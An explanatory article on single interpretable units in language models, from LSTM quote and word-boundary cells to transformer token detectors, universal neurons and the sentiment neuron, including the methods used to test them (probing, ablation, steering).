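# Single neurons for sentiment, syntax, gender and word sequences in language models, and what they showed

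## What does it mean to say that a neuron stands for something?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Researchers call each of these numbers a unit, or a neuron by analogy with the brain. Since 2015 they have reported units whose values track a property that a person could name, such as whether a grammatical subject is singular or plural, a gendered association, a fixed run of characters or, in the best-known case, whether a review is favourable. Each report claims that a neuron stands for such a property. How much that claim means depends on which number in the network it concerns and how the researchers tested it.

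### Predicting the next token

The pieces of text are called tokens, and a token may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, used characters. Their copy of *War and Peace* contained 87 different characters, so at each step the network produced 87 scores, one for each. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and training adjusts the network's weights so that the character that came next gets a higher probability. Nobody labels quotation marks, verbs or moods in the text. If a unit comes to track one of these, it does so because tracking it helped prediction, or as a side effect of something else that did.

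In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) work through the arithmetic of a single neuron. Three units in one layer have values, called activations, of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron in the next layer multiplies them by its weights (0.34, −0.02 and 1.01) and adds the products to get about 0.67. It then applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its activation is 0.67. Another neuron in that layer, with weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a negative sum from the same inputs, so its activation is 0. Functions like ReLU are called nonlinearities, and without them a stack of layers would amount to one weighted sum.

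### The LSTM cell

The early reports concerned recurrent networks, which process a text one token at a time and carry a summary of the earlier tokens forward. In a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the summary consists of two vectors, a memory *c* and a hidden state *h*. Each entry of *c* is a memory cell. Two equations update them:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$

$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

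The subscript *t* marks the position in the text, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The vectors *f*, *i* and *o* are the gates, with entries between 0 and 1. The network recomputes them at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate *f* sets how much of a cell's old content is kept. The input gate *i* sets how much of a candidate value *g*, between −1 and 1, is added. The output gate *o* sets how much of the content appears in *h*, the only one of the two vectors passed to the rest of the network.

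If a cell holds 0.8, with its forget gate at 1 and its input gate at 0, it keeps that value from token to token for as long as the gates stay there. If the forget gate then drops to 0, the input gate rises to 1 and the candidate is −0.5, the cell's value becomes −0.5. When the output gate is at 0, the cell keeps its value but has no effect on the current prediction. Karpathy and colleagues found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so a value written early in a passage could last a long time.

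### The transformer block

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, keep a separate vector for every token. This vector is the hidden state, also known as the residual stream, and each layer of the network changes it by adding something to it. An attention block brings in information from other tokens. A feed-forward block, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then works on each token's vector alone. Leaving attention aside, the MLP step in a model of the GPT type is

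$$h \leftarrow h + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{fc}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{fc}}\big) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

γ rescales the hidden state, and the matrix $W_{\text{fc}}$ computes many weighted sums of its entries. The nonlinearity σ then acts on each sum separately. The matrix $W_{\text{proj}}$ turns the result back into a vector of the original length so that it can be added to the hidden state. The two *b* terms are learned constants.

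Researchers have used "neuron" for three different numbers in these networks. In work on LSTMs, it usually means a memory cell or the matching entry of *h*. In work on transformers, it sometimes means a hidden dimension, one coordinate of the hidden state, and sometimes an MLP neuron, one entry of σ's output before the output projection. An MLP neuron has its own input weights, which determine what it responds to, and its own output weights, which determine what it adds to the hidden state. A hidden dimension is more like a running total to which every block so far has contributed.

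### Why some units have a better claim to meaning

A list of numbers gives a point's coordinates, which change if someone rotates the axes. A claim about one unit is a claim about one axis. If the axes are arbitrary, there is no more reason to study a single unit than a random mixture of units.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words at a network's input, as an example of a representation with no privileged basis. If we multiply all the vectors by a random invertible matrix, and multiply the weights that come next by its inverse, every coordinate changes but the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

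A nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately prevents this. Suppose two units have the sums 1 and −1. ReLU turns them into 1 and 0. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, the point's coordinates become 1.41 and 0. ReLU changes neither, and turning the axes back gives 1 and −1. The result depends on the axes along which ReLU acts, so the architecture makes the units' own axes special, which is called having a privileged basis. LSTM gates have the same effect. Each gate value multiplies the content of only one cell, and rotating the memory would mix a cell that keeps its content with one that has just dropped it.

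A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with single units but doesn't guarantee it. A network can also store more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues treat a privileged basis as necessary for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, and they use the word "neuron" only for units in such a basis.

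In theory, hidden dimensions fail that condition. Every block reads the hidden state and writes to it through weight matrices that could be adjusted to cancel out a rotation, which is why *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), a search for interpretable units in GPT-type models, looked at MLP neurons instead. In practice, the coordinates are not quite arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) studied a model with 1,280 hidden dimensions and found that 20 to 60 of them reached extreme values in a typical layer. Randomly rotating the same activations removed the excess of extreme values. The experiments ruled out the normalisation step as the cause and all but ruled out rounding error, which left Adam, a widely used training algorithm, as the main candidate. Adam scales each weight's update separately, so its updates depend on the choice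 of coordinates. A later experiment on a small model, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation, since the effect was absent after training with plain gradient descent.

An extreme coordinate need not mean anything, though. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested 12 language models more directly for shared and interpretable content. They took a target, such as a unit in another model or people's ratings of how pleasant a word is, picked the hidden dimension that correlated with it best on part of the data, and measured the correlation on the rest. Then they repeated this after randomly rotating the axes. Between models, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The gap is tiny, but the original axes did better in all twelve comparisons.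 A rotation optimised for the purpose beat the original axes by much more. So a hidden dimension can carry somewhat more of this content than a random direction does, but the architecture gives less support to a study that finds a meaningful hidden dimension than to a study of LSTM cells or MLP neurons.

### From looking at a unit to changing it

Suppose a model writes both English and French, and one of its units, F, seems to have a high activation whenever the text is French.

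The easiest evidence to gather comes from looking at a unit's values alongside the text. Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of a text by the value of a cell, and other researchers collect the inputs on which a unit reaches its highest values. This is a good way to form a hypothesis, but French passages would also top the list if F responded to accented letters or to the word "de". A list of top examples also leaves out everything the unit does at middling values. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) found that visualising activations was not enough to determine what their networks were computing.

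Their answer was an early form of the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. Their networks solved nested sums such as 8 − ((5 − 7) − 2). A network can do this by finishing each bracket before combining the results, or by keeping a running total and tracking the signs, and the two methods require different intermediate values. Results from probes trained to recover those values suggested that the networks used something close to the running total. These probes read the whole hidden state. A probe that reads only one unit tests that unit, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used such probes to search for single neurons. If a threshold on F alone sorts 98% of new passages correctly, including French ones without accents, then F predicts French, and this rules out the rival explanation about accents.

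Evidence that a neuron's activation tracks F doesn't show that the model uses F. *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports that the activations of 27,122 neurons differed between literary and AI-generated prose, yet removing these neurons often improved the literary quality of the model's writing.

To find out whether a model needs a unit, researchers ablate it by setting it to zero or to its average value, then see what changes. If ablating F only lowers the rate at which the model continues French passages in French from 95% to 94%, the model hardly needs F. F may still play a part, because other units can carry the same information. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) found this redundancy in groups of 53 to 92 neurons, selected from 9,216 for how well they identified text from particular AI generators. For five of six generators, replacing the group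 with average values did not substantially harm a probe that read all the neurons, since thousands of others were correlated with the replaced ones.

A large drop is easier to interpret, but some of the damage may come from putting the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The result has also been shown only for the texts tested. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, another feature might compensate on different texts.

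In steering, researchers hold a unit at a chosen value while the model runs. If they fix F at its usual French level in the middle of an English passage, and the model switches to French in most trials, then F is enough to bring about French, at least in that setting. The effect can depend on the setting. Feucht and Bau describe an image generator in which turning up the "door" units added doors to buildings but not to the sky. Successful steering also doesn't show that F is the mechanism by which the model normally chooses French. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that when any intervention changes the output, it shows that the researcher has found one way to change it, and other routes through the network may work equally well.

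In the example so far, F predicts French and is enough to produce it, but is hardly needed for it. Other combinations are also possible. Ablating F might ruin the model's French while steering F does nothing, because another unit also has to be active. F might predict French perfectly even though neither ablating nor steering it has any effect, like a thermometer in a room whose heating runs on a timer. A unit that is always on predicts nothing, but the rest of the network might still depend on it.

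Studies also disagree about what makes a component sufficient for a behavior. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) swaps a component's activations between two sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and calls the component sufficient if the predicted verb shifts towards that of the other sentence. Some studies of gender use a similar swap to measure indirect effects. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test. It switches off all the MLP neurons in a span of layers except the ones being tested and 17 that are always on, then checks whether the model still makes its original prediction. Six MLP neurons in six different layers passed both this test and an ablation test for the agreement between "an" and a following vowel.

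### Grandmother cells

The phrase "stands for" suggests one unit per thing. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called that arrangement a local representation. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many things. They saw practical advantages in distributed representations. For example, when a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its connections also raises its estimate that gorillas like them, because the patterns for the two animals overlap. If each animal had a separate unit, what the network learned about chimpanzees would not carry over to gorillas without an added mechanism.

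Neuroscientists were already arguing about the same contrast under the name of the grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother or to something equally specific. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the term to a tall tale that Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the tale, a surgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards, Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same kind of cell in 1967.

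Lettvin's story describes an ablation experiment in which the surgeon has to remove every one of the cells. Gross notes that many neurons might respond to the same grandmother, so losing one or two would not stop a person from recognizing her. Local coding therefore does not make any single unit necessary. This weakens an argument in *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016), which treats the lack of any reported patient who lost recognition of just one familiar object as evidence against the causal efficacy of such cells. Duplicate cells could explain the absence of such patients equally well.

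Real neurons have mostly turned out to be less exclusive than the one in the story. The monkey neurons that prefer faces usually fire for a variety of faces, if more weakly. *The Value of Failure in Science* (Barwich, 2019) recounts that in human patients, cells that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends*. The researchers who recorded these cells called this sparse coding, in which a small group of neurons is active for any one person and each neuron in the group responds to more than one person. Sparse coding lies between the local and distributed extremes, but much nearer to the local one.

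## Which units respond to particular characters, words and phrases?

The first such units to draw attention tracked punctuation and page layout in networks that read one character at a time. Researchers found them by eye. Later studies looked in transformers for neurons that respond to words and phrases, and counted them across whole models.

### Cells for quotation marks and line lengths

Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs on two texts, *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). In the best models they found a memory cell whose value was high at the start of each line and fell slowly until the next newline. Another cell switched on inside quotation marks. Others switched on inside comments and strings or in the parentheses after "if", and one became more active as the code became more deeply indented.

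Such cells could help a network predict the next character. In this copy of *War and Peace*, for example, a new line began about every 70 characters, so the distance from the last newline helps predict the next one. To check whether the LSTM used distant text, Karpathy and colleagues compared it with a model that saw only the previous 20 characters. The LSTM did much better on newlines. On the closing braces that end blocks of kernel code, the two models were almost level when the opening brace was at most 20 characters back. The LSTM's lead grew as that distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. These comparisons measured the whole network's performance, and Karpathy and colleagues did not ablate the line-length cell or any other to measure its contribution.

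The quote cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, even though training could not correct the network over that distance. Training corrects a recurrent network by working backwards from an error through the steps that led to it. To save computation, Karpathy and colleagues stopped this process after 100 characters, so if the network failed to predict the end of a 230-character quotation, the correction could not reach the step where the quotation began. Anyone could write suitable weights by hand, but it was doubtful whether training on real text would ever produce a cell that remembered an opening quotation mark for that long.

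Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalized to longer ones. The LSTM equations make this plausible. To hold its value through a 50-character quotation, a cell needs a forget gate that stays near 1 for ordinary letters and drops at the closing mark. Neither condition depends on how many characters have passed, so the same weights can work for 230 characters.

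In the blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) estimated that about 5% of cells had interesting and interpretable behaviour. This was an impression, since he gave no test that a cell had to pass. The post also shows four units that he picked because they looked interesting, all entries of the hidden state *h* in a network trained on Wikipedia. One was active inside web addresses. Another was active inside the double square brackets that mark a Wikipedia link, but only after the second bracket, which suggests that another unit tracked the number of brackets. Karpathy called his readings "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is largely distributed.

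### Word boundaries

Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018) examined every unit of a smaller network, a single-layer LSTM with 256 units trained on about 7 million characters of English Wikipedia, in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*. ("Indicatement" is a nonexistent word that the network generated.) For each unit, they listed the five places in the text where its activation was largest in absolute value. About 40 of the lists made sense to a human reader. One unit peaked at closing punctuation, and another peaked partway through words such as "concentration" and "recreation", just before a suffix like "-tion".

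The unit that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez studied most closely peaked at the ends of words. They concluded that it probably signals the end of a familiar string of letters, rather than just predicting that a space comes next. It also peaked after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly", but not at a closing bracket, which a space usually follows. Its correlation with the probability that the network gave to a space was only 0.08.

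This would also make it a detector of some morpheme boundaries. Morphemes are the meaningful parts of a word, such as "drink" and "-ing". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez trained a probe on the network's full hidden state to split words into morphemes. They scored it with F1, which penalizes both missed boundaries and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The probe scored 68.9 on boundaries where a word could have ended, as in "drink+ing", but 27.6 on boundaries where it could not, as in "dis+like". It also split "antenna" into "ant" and "enna". The network seems to have learned about morphemes mainly through their resemblance to whole words.

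Kementchedjhieva and Lopez thought they might have been lucky, and that another network might have no such unit. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) reports a good test of this, using LSTMs trained on English, German and Italian text with all the spaces removed. Even without spaces to predict, each network had a unit whose activation correlated with the ends of words, at 0.58 in English, 0.69 in German and 0.57 in Italian. The first search missed all three because it only accepted correlations above 0.70, which shows how much the number of "specialized" units can depend on the threshold.

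A probe that applied a single threshold to this unit found word endings in running text with an F1 of 86 to 88, compared with 92 to 93 for a probe that used the whole layer. A harder test had equal numbers of endings and non-endings, and used only words absent from the probe's training data. There the single-unit probe was 76% to 81% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Its mistakes were often reasonable for a network that reads from left to right. In English, the unit peaked after "But" in the surname "Buttrich", and in German it marked a word ending after "sie" (she) in "sieben" (seven).

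So the boundary unit was not specific to one training run, and it did not depend on spaces. But it was much weaker in simpler recurrent networks without gates, where the best single unit scored only 66 to 71. A probe of the whole layer still reached 85 to 92, so those networks held much of the same information, spread over more units. Neither study ablated the boundary unit.

### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

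An MLP neuron, unlike an LSTM cell, has no memory of its own. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way of reading what each neuron does. Without the constant terms, a feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Here *x* is the vector that enters the layer, and *f* is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. Each neuron *i* has a key $k_i$, made up of its input weights, and a value $v_i$, made up of its output weights. The layer multiplies *x* by each key to get a score for how well they match. Applying *f* to the score gives the neuron's activation $m_i$. The layer then multiplies each value by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. If *f* is ReLU and three neurons have scores of 1.5, 0.2 and −3, the output is $1.5v_1 + 0.2v_2$, because ReLU turns the negative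 score into 0.

Each value is a list of numbers that can be read as a prediction of the next token. The network's last matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value by this matrix and applied a softmax to rank the possible next tokens by probability. In their illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and the corresponding value gives most of its probability to "while".

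They tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer, 160 in all, and ran the model on every sentence in its training data, cut off after each word in turn. For each neuron, they collected the 25 fragments that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of them.

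The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, meaning that the fragments shared a word or phrase, usually at the end. One neuron in layer 1 activated strongly on text ending in "substitutes". From layer 10 up, patterns of meaning became more common. A neuron in layer 13 responded to unfinished time ranges, such as "between 3 pm and 7", and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. In a larger sample of 1,600 neurons, deleting the last token of a fragment changed the activation less in the upper layers, which fits this division.

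One neuron in layer 5 shows a shallow pattern, with 21 of its 25 fragments ending in "press". Some of these are about players who press a button and others are about journalists, so the neuron responds to the spelling more than the meaning. The student also found a second pattern, news, in four fragments, and three fitted neither.

The annotation has weaknesses because three fragments out of 25 is a low bar, a single student judged each neuron, and labels drawn from top examples can mislead. Neurons also averaged 3.6 patterns each, rather than a single meaning.

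The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's highest-ranked token came next in the neuron's top example. This almost never happened in layers 1 to 10, but the rate rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. A random guess would succeed 0.0004% of the time, so the link between keys and values is real, but the test found no match for the great majority of neurons. The early layers may do badly because they encode tokens differently from the final layer, which would make the final matrix unsuitable for reading them. A few neurons fit the theory very well. One in layer 15 had a value whose highest-ranked token was "part", and "part" came next in 92% of the neuron's 50 top examples, such as "owing in large part".

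Even these neurons seldom determine a prediction alone. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. When a neuron's top prediction did match the layer's, the predicted token was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". *Key-value memory* is a fair description of the arithmetic, but the layer's output combines hundreds of memories.

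Still, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found only a small difference in interpretability between the neurons and a newer unit of analysis, the features of sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

### Neurons that detect a single token

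Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, used counts of neuron activations instead of annotation. They studied OPT, a family of openly available transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each MLP neuron's activation is either zero or positive, and they only had to record which neurons were active.

Many neurons stayed at zero throughout when Voita and colleagues ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, law, computer code and other text. The researchers call these neurons dead. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. Dead neurons were common only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

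Some of the living neurons in the first half responded to a single word. A neuron counted as a token detector if it responded to between one and five tokens, was active at least 95% of the time when one of them appeared, and had at least 95% of its activations on those tokens. This test is much stricter than a list of top examples because it covers all of the neuron's activity on more than 5 million tokens. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. The tokens in a group were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather" with and without a space in front.

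Voita and colleagues explain dead neurons and token detectors in the same way. In their account, early layers deal with words and short phrases, and a large model has enough neurons to give many of these a neuron of their own. Later layers deal with finer shades of meaning, which far outnumber the neurons. The detectors in each layer mostly covered different tokens from those in the layers below, so the largest model had detectors for more than 10,000 tokens in total. Its 5,351 detectors were still a small share of its neurons, since a single layer has over 35,000. Voita and colleagues also found detectors for two- and three-token sequences, though *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* describes compound words that several neurons encode jointly.

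Voita and colleagues found that, surprisingly, more than 80% of token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. For example, the output weights of a "weather" neuron in layer 5 lower the score of "weather" and raise the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow the word. Geva and colleagues had looked only at the tokens that a value promotes, while Voita and colleagues also looked at the tokens it suppresses.

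Removing the current token makes sense because a transformer's hidden state begins as a representation of that token and has to end as a prediction of the next one. The word after "weather" is rarely "weather" again, so removing it helps the prediction. Before this finding, researchers had mostly assumed that later additions to the hidden state gradually obscured the current token. But Voita and colleagues inferred the removal from the neurons' output weights, and did not ablate the detectors to see whether the current token then persisted.

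Other neurons responded to a token's position regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons were each active in regularly spaced stretches of the text, offset so that together they covered every position. They resemble the line-length cell, but track distance from the start of the text rather than from the last newline. Voita and colleagues take them as evidence against the key-value theory as a general account, because their keys match no pattern in the text and their values do not seem to favour any meaningful set of tokens. Neurons with this regular on-and-off pattern were common in the smaller models and absent from the largest.

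The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons, and its neurons did not specialize in a few tokens as those in the other OPT models did. Unlike the others, it rescales the hidden state after each block instead of before. If this one design choice can remove the whole pattern, the counts from OPT may not apply to transformers of other designs.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

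Training starts from random weights, which vary with the random seed. A neuron for "weather" that appears in one training run but not in another with a different seed may be an accident of the first run. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that appear in every run. They recorded the activations of all 98,304 MLP neurons in each of five GPT-2 medium models, which differed only in their seeds, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most closely.

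With so many candidates, the best match will look fairly good even if the neurons have nothing special in common. So Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after randomly rotating the activations of each layer in the other models, and subtracted the result:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m} \right)$$

*M* is the set of other models, ρ is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of model *m*, and ρ̄ is the same correlation after the rotation. If a neuron's highest correlations average 0.8 with the original neurons and 0.2 with the rotated ones, its excess correlation is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit has no principled basis.

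Only 1,253 neurons passed, a little over 1%. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, which is from another model family, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

The few neurons that passed were usually easy to interpret. The most common type, found mostly in the first two layers, responded to one word or part of a word, much like the token detectors in OPT. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded most strongly to the letter on its own and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Another neuron activated when the previous token contained a comma. Others responded to broader categories, such as medical text or places in Canada.

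Many universal neurons had near-duplicates within the same model. Few of these had the same weights, so they may activate similarly on common inputs but differently on rare ones. Combining their outputs may also average out their separate errors.

Gurnee and colleagues found a different kind of suppression in GPT-2. The OPT detectors suppress the current token, while some neurons near the end of GPT-2 suppress tokens that might come next, such as years between 1700 and 2050. Oddly, these neurons were active far more often when the next token was a year. Gurnee and colleagues think they respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and temper the effect of neurons that promote years.

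Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations of some neurons to test their effects. One neuron in the last layer had large output weights but almost no direct effect on the score of any token. When they held its activation at higher values, the ranking of the correct next token hardly moved, but the model spread its probability more evenly over the vocabulary. The neuron can apparently lower the model's confidence without changing which tokens it favors. They caution that the model may not normally use the neuron in this way.

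Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked universal neurons through training in five copies of GPT-2 small. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of those universal at one checkpoint remained so at the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changed them very little.

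Taken literally, the second result means that removing about 95% of GPT-2 small's MLP neurons would barely reduce its performance. This is hard to reconcile with Geva and colleagues' finding that each layer combines hundreds of active neurons, and the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it heavily. The ablation also removed whole groups of neurons at once, with by far the largest effect in the first layer, so it does not show that any single universal neuron matters.

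Gurnee and colleagues read the low share of universal neurons as further evidence that the single neuron is the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does. However, the method looks for one-to-one matches, so it may miss a property that one model represents with two neurons and another with five. Models could therefore learn much the same things but store them differently, and still have a low share of universal neurons. Both studies also covered only models with at most a few hundred million parameters.

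### Quotation marks and line lengths in newer models

More recent work has returned to two of the properties that Karpathy and colleagues found in 2015. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to few others. A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. A part of the model with only 12 components and 9 connections handles this almost perfectly. An early MLP produces two signals, one for whether a token is a quotation mark and one for which kind. At later tokens, attention uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to predict the closing mark.

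*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines two MLP neurons, one that responds to double quotation marks and one that responds to single ones. Its examples are a random sample from the contexts that make up 90% of each neuron's activation, which gives a fairer picture than the few strongest would. A neuron in another sparse model responds to verbs of speaking and has its lowest values on "is" and "are".

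The LSTM's quote cell had to hold a value for the whole quotation because the LSTM had no other way to access the opening mark. A transformer can look back at the mark through attention, so its quote neurons only need to respond when the mark appears. Much of this circuit's simplicity comes from how these models were trained, and an ordinary transformer may use a more complicated circuit to close strings.

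In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to add up the tokens' lengths. It represents the running count as a position along a curve in a space of a few dimensions. Learned features each respond to one part of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of a room. Attention heads then transform the curve to estimate how much of the line is left. Experiments that altered the model's internal state supported this account, and certain sequences of characters disrupted the count.

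In 2015 a single cell seemed to track the same quantity, with a value that fell steadily from the start of a line to its end. The two results are not directly comparable, because Karpathy and colleagues coloured text by the value of one cell at a time and could not have seen a curve that ran through several cells.

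## How much of a review's sentiment did one neuron hold?

The best-known single unit in a language model is an LSTM memory cell whose value tracked whether a review was favourable. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported that this cell, later known as the sentiment neuron, held almost all of their network's information about sentiment. Besides colouring text by the cell's value, they measured how well it classified thousands of reviews and changed its value while the network was generating text.

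### A network trained on 82 million reviews

Radford and colleagues wanted to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones using few labelled examples. Other researchers had tried this with networks trained on books, and the results were weak. Radford and colleagues suspected that books were the wrong kind of text and that the networks were too small. They trained a larger network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes of text. (In English, one byte is nearly always one character.)

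The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current character has more influence on how the hidden state changes. It had a single layer of 4,096 units, and one pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors. Its only task was to predict the next byte, and it received no sentiment labels.

To classify a review, Radford and colleagues ran the network over it and recorded the final value of every memory cell, after the tanh function had mapped it to between −1 and 1. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, or probe, on these 4,096 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the review is favourable. The labelled examples changed only the probe's weights, not the LSTM's.

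On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was 91.8% accurate. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2%. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed 232 labelled sentences to match that combination and only 11 to match an earlier network trained on 6,920.

### How a penalty on weights exposed the unit

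Eleven examples are far too few to set 4,096 weights, unless most of the weights can be zero. Radford and colleagues had trained the classifier with an L1 penalty, which encourages exactly that. Training minimises

$$-\sum_n \log p(y_n \mid x_n) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{4096} |w_i|$$

where $x_n$ is the list of 4,096 numbers for review *n* and $y_n$ is its label. The first sum shrinks as the classifier gives more probability to the correct labels. The second grows with the size of every weight $w_i$, and λ sets how much each weight costs. A weight stays at zero unless it improves the predictions by more than it costs. The trained classifier used surprisingly few units, and when Radford and colleagues looked at how much each one contributed, they found the sentiment neuron.

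Radford and colleagues then fitted a single threshold to this unit and ignored the rest. On IMDB, a collection of full-length film reviews, the threshold was right 92.30% of the time, only 0.58 percentage points below the 92.88% achieved by the classifier with all 4,096 units. They concluded that this unit held almost all the information about sentiment.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. Adding other units would have improved the accuracy very little even if they carried the same information. An L1 penalty can even hide such duplicates. Suppose unit A is 1 for favourable reviews and −1 for unfavourable ones, and unit B is 0.5 and −0.5. Either unit separates the reviews perfectly. To raise the score of a favourable review by 2, the classifier needs a weight of 2 on A or 4 on B, and the penalty is half as large for the weight on A. Training will therefore put all the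 weight on A, which makes B look irrelevant.

### Reading and writing with the sentiment neuron

The unit's value changed as the network processed a review. In OpenAI's examples, it shifted sharply at words like "best" and "horrendous", and also shifted at the ends of phrases and sentences. In a complaint that something "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is different from an estimate for the whole review.

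Radford and colleagues also had the network write reviews while they held the unit at 1 or −1 for every character. At 1, the network wrote praise for trousers, hammocks and kitchen cords. At −1, it wrote complaints about broken products and wasted money, but some of these reviews also contained praise. One began with "Great little item" and then described how hard it was to attach. They suggest the praise may come from the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

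So the unit can influence what the network writes, but the evidence is fairly limited. It consists of a handful of random samples, with no count of how often the intervention worked and no comparison with other units. Holding the unit at an extreme value for a whole review also puts the network in an unusual state, because the value normally changes from phrase to phrase.

### Yelp reviews and longer texts

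The classifier did less well on Yelp reviews of local businesses. Its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, and using ten thousand times as many added little more than one percentage point. With the full set of 598,000 reviews, it reached 95.22%. A simple classifier that counted common words and phrases of up to five words did slightly better, at 95.64%.

Radford and colleagues offer several explanations. Yelp reviewers write about hospitality and atmosphere, which matter little in reviews of products. A network that reads one character at a time may also give most weight to the last few sentences of a long text. And a linear classifier on top of a fixed network will stop improving at some point, however many labeled examples it gets. On tasks further from reviews, such as judging whether two descriptions of pictures have similar meanings, the network did poorly.

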